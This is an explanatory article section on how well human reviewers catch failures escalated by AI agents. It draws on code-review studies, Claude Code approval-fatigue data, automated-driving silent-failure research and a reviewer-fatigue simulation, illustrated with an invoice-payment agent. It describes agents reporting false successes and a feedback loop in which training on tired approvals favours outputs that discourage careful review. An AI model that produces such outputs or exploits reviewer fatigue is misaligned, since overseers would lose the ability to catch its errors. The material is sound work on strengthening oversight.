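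A failed check is the other good reason to act early. If a count query at step 10 shows that invoices from supplier 9 are missing, the total will be wrong unless the agent gets them. The agent can still continue with suppliers 10 to 12 while a clerk contacts supplier 9, as long as the harness holds the payments. Stopping immediately makes more sense when the remaining steps are expensive or depend on the missing data.

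The order of the steps affects how often a company has to make this decision. An agent that paid each supplier right after reading its invoices would take up to 12 irreversible steps, and each might need a clerk. If the agent leaves all the payments until the end, the company has only one decision to make, when the agent has all the data it will get.

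## Does a human reviewer catch what is escalated?

When the harness holds the payments for a single decision at the end of the run, the outcome depends heavily on the clerk who makes that decision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% also relied mainly on human evaluation. Anyone who sets a threshold for escalation assumes that human review helps, but in recent experiments people missed most of the failures that weren't pointed out to them.

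### Reviewing an agent's code

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the last two it contained one that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

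Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the error, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had tried to check the code, and the table shows how far they got.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked more than the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
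| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors without going through all of these stages. The biggest drop came early, because many people only reran the example they were given or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, since the balance should then be zero. A clerk has a similar problem with supplier 9. Adding up the 50 invoices again only confirms the agent's figure, so the clerk has to ask how many invoices there should be.

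Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent error and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, although these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants fixed 28% of silent errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing their earlier results. Their checks became better targeted but not more frequent. Feedback may train reviewers, though practice could also explain the improvement. The share fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher, so the 39% is not a general rate.

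A visible failure seems to make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people. If the effect is real, a clerk who has just dealt with supplier 7's timeout may check the next run more carefully, then relax after one good result.

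*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects.

These results lower the value of a review. In the earlier example, $680 of reviews prevented $4,200 in losses because the clerks recognised all 42 false successes. If they recognised 39%, they would catch about 17 and prevent about $1,700 in losses. The reviews would still be worthwhile, but the clerks would approve about 25 false successes. Real clerks may do better or worse. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most oversight experiments use artificial tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

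### Approving requests one at a time

Some agents ask for permission before each risky action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. One permission request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for this loss of attention. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions.

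Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had little to lose. But the dangerous command was written out in front of them, which should make it easier to catch than 30 missing invoices. If the clerks in the example caught only 13.6% of the false successes, they would prevent about $570 in losses, less than the $680 cost of the reviews. A $5 review should be more thorough than a click on a permission request, but the company can't assume it is.

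Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject many plans because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they find. But the difference suggests that people think harder about a decision that covers a whole piece of work, which is another reason to put all the invoice payments into one decision.

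### Cars that fail without warning

Researchers knew about these problems long before AI agents. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recounts later work on automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Hospitals and security teams have a related problem, alert fatigue, in which frequent alarms wear down people's attention.

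Research on automated driving directly tests whether people notice a failure that the system doesn't report. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these silent failures from takeover requests, in which the car signals the driver to take control.

UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems* summarises a simulator experiment with 72 people. The probability of a collision was 6% when drivers received a warning and up to 52% when they didn't. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) describe what appears to be the same experiment in more detail in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*. The car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, and when a collision was less than five seconds away, the screen either told the driver to brake or showed nothing.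 They excluded 22 of the 72 participants, so the collision figures may come from fewer than 72 people.

Two German experiments used real cars on a test track. In DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024), 49 people read, wrote e-mails or did something similar while the car seemed to drive itself. When it drifted towards the oncoming lane without a warning, nobody took over safely in time. Six reacted late but barely kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. When the car asked them to take over, they were ready after an average of 5.1 seconds, although four never tried.

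Distraction explains only part of this. In an earlier experiment with 36 people, TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) compared drivers who had a task on a tablet with drivers who only had to watch the car. Without a warning, 58% to 89% of takeovers failed among drivers with the tablet task, depending on the situation, compared with 24% to 61% among those who only had to watch.

By contrast, McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures*, tested 64 drivers in a simulator and found no significant effect of warnings on how quickly they took over. The researchers had told the drivers to stay focused and keep their hands on the wheel, and they describe the result as a best case for silent failures. The danger was also easy to see because a car ahead had stopped or was braking. The analysis left out 11 drives that ended in a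 crash, so it could not show whether warnings prevent crashes. Alambeigi and McDonald (2023), in *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence*, reanalyzed what appears to be the same data and found that silent failures delayed drivers only slightly but left them significantly closer to a collision.

A clerk has minutes to react, compared with a driver's seconds, but looking at the screen may not reveal the problem the way looking up shows a driver the oncoming lane. Nothing looks wrong in supplier 9's 50 invoices, so the extra time helps only if the clerk uses it to get information that isn't on the screen.

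### When more reviews catch fewer errors

A company might respond to a low catch rate by escalating more runs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show how this could make the system less safe. Turan labelled 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many chosen because they were hard to judge. The labels were "safe" for 42, "approval" for 52 and "blocked" for 31.

Three language models, given different instructions to simulate reviewers, then labelled the same actions. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one 45. These results don't show how much people would disagree, but they illustrate that reviewers need to know how much risk the company accepts, or their verdicts will depend on their own tolerance for it.

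Turan then assumed that a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and gets worse after that. If C is this capacity and ℓ is the number of reviews so far, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 80% at the 35th review and 20% from the 65th onwards. The next table shows the share of dangerous actions that got through, either because the system never escalated them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

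| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when everything was escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part, and Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. Turan acknowledges that this choice causes safety to peak below full escalation. Anthropic's experiment supports the idea that attention falls as requests accumulate, but its testers started at about 17%, far below the perfect reviewer in the model. The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how many runs a real company should escalate.

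Sending a reviewer more runs could plausibly reduce the number of errors caught. Suppose a clerk reviews 100 runs with 20 errors and catches 60% of them, or 12. The company then adds another 100 low-risk runs with 2 errors. If the extra work lowers the clerk's catch rate to 50%, the clerk finds only 11 of the 22 errors, one fewer than before, despite doing twice as many reviews. Whether this happens depends on how good the score is and how quickly the clerk tires. A company can find out by comparing catch rates on busy and quiet days.

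### Whether reviewing erodes the skill it needs

A tired clerk can recover with rest, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents also damages the reviewer's abilities over time. A clerk who used to collect the invoices knows that supplier 9 usually sends about 80. After a year of approving the agent's totals, the clerk may forget this, and a new clerk may never learn it.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will favour outputs that discourage careful review. If the company sets its threshold from the clerk's verdicts, the failures the clerk misses will also loosen it.

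Mitchell and colleagues support their argument with research on automation, critical thinking and AI-assisted writing, along with developers' own accounts. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible, but much of it concerns people who use AI for their own work, and it doesn't establish how quickly reviewers of agents lose skill. In the programming experiment, people who often delegated work to agents caught about as many silent errors as those who seldom did, but the experiment was a single session, so it couldn't measure changes in skill over time.

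Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. This is a good reason not to rely on adaptation, but it doesn't show that it will fail.

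Mitchell and colleagues write that better explanations and logs help, but that an explanation can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. The user studies of computer-operating agents support this view. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

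The third objection is that better-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable answers over correct ones. But a company doesn't need a perfectly aligned agent to rely less on reviewers. Anthropic's classifier did much better than the testers at blocking dangerous commands, which is a strong argument for automating that kind of check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The result also doesn't apply to missing data, because the classifier checks for dangerous actions, not incomplete totals.

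#### Measuring and maintaining the skill

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the agent. They also suggest that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work, and that companies should not set targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

The most useful proposal for setting a threshold is to plant known errors in the work reviewers receive. The company could remove 30 invoices from a few past runs and mix those runs in with the clerk's usual cases, without making the payments. The share of planted errors that the clerk misses is the error rate to use in the cost rule. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the clerk catches 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the true rate could be from about 19% to 64%.

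Such tests also monitor the clerk, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use this kind of data to evaluate staff. A clerk who fears this may reject good results to be safe, which would make the measured catch rate misleading.

### What to show the reviewer

An escalation message should tell the clerk what is missing, what the system has checked and what depends on the result. If a count query has found supplier 9's gap and the harness is holding all the payments, the message could contain the following.

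| Part of the message | In the invoice run |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Pay $200,000 to the ten suppliers with complete records now, or hold everything? |
| What is missing | All of supplier 7's invoices, because the query timed out, and 30 of supplier 9's 80 |
| Likely size of the gap | About $75,000, based on last quarter's payments |
| What the system checked | For the ten other suppliers, the number of invoices matches the database's count |
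| What nobody has checked | Whether the database itself is complete, which would require the suppliers' own statements |
| What depends on the answer | The payments at step 15 and Friday's cash forecast |
| If nobody answers | The payments stay on hold, and late fees begin on Monday |

The row on what nobody has checked matters most when the system hasn't found the gap. Without the count query, a reviewer could not learn from the message that 30 invoices were missing, but could learn that nobody had compared the number of invoices with an independent source. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly suggest that systems should explain what passing checks establish and highlight untested requirements, but they did not test whether this helps.

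A driving experiment offers some indirect support. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested displays on 48 drivers in a simulator, using only silent failures. One display drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a pedestrian without a box was one the car had missed. Another showed the car's planned path. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation most, while the planned path increased their trust more than the boxes did. For an invoice agent, the equivalent of the boxes would be a list of all 12 suppliers with the number of invoices expected and received from each. A polished explanation of how the agent reached its total would be closer to the planned path, and might increase the clerk's trust without revealing that invoices were missing.

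Whether the message should include a risk score depends on what the reviewer is deciding. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* recommends showing the agent's confidence when the reviewer must judge whether a recommendation is correct. AWS considers that confidence less useful when the reviewer must decide whether to allow a risky action, because the agent would not have proposed an action it assessed as wrong. The reviewer should then see evidence from independent checks. In the invoice run, the agent's confidence could help the clerk judge the total, but the decision to pay should be based on the invoice counts.

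AWS also recommends explaining each score in plain language and showing similar past decisions. A note that supplier 9 had between 75 and 90 unpaid invoices in each of the last six months would make 50 look suspicious. The company could also ask the clerk for an estimate before showing the agent's figure, so that the figure doesn't influence the clerk. Mitchell and colleagues list this among their remedies and call it "pre-commitment".

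### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act as requiring that overseers be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. They criticise governance frameworks for containing little about whether people can realistically do all this at every decision.

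Under the Act, this duty was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so a company should check which date is in force for its own system.

An agent that only pays a company's suppliers probably doesn't count as high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and assessing individuals' creditworthiness, so it could cover an agent that summarised incomplete bank records for a decision on someone's loan. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. But if a company has to show that its oversight is effective, a test with planted errors would be better evidence than a record of who clicked "approve".
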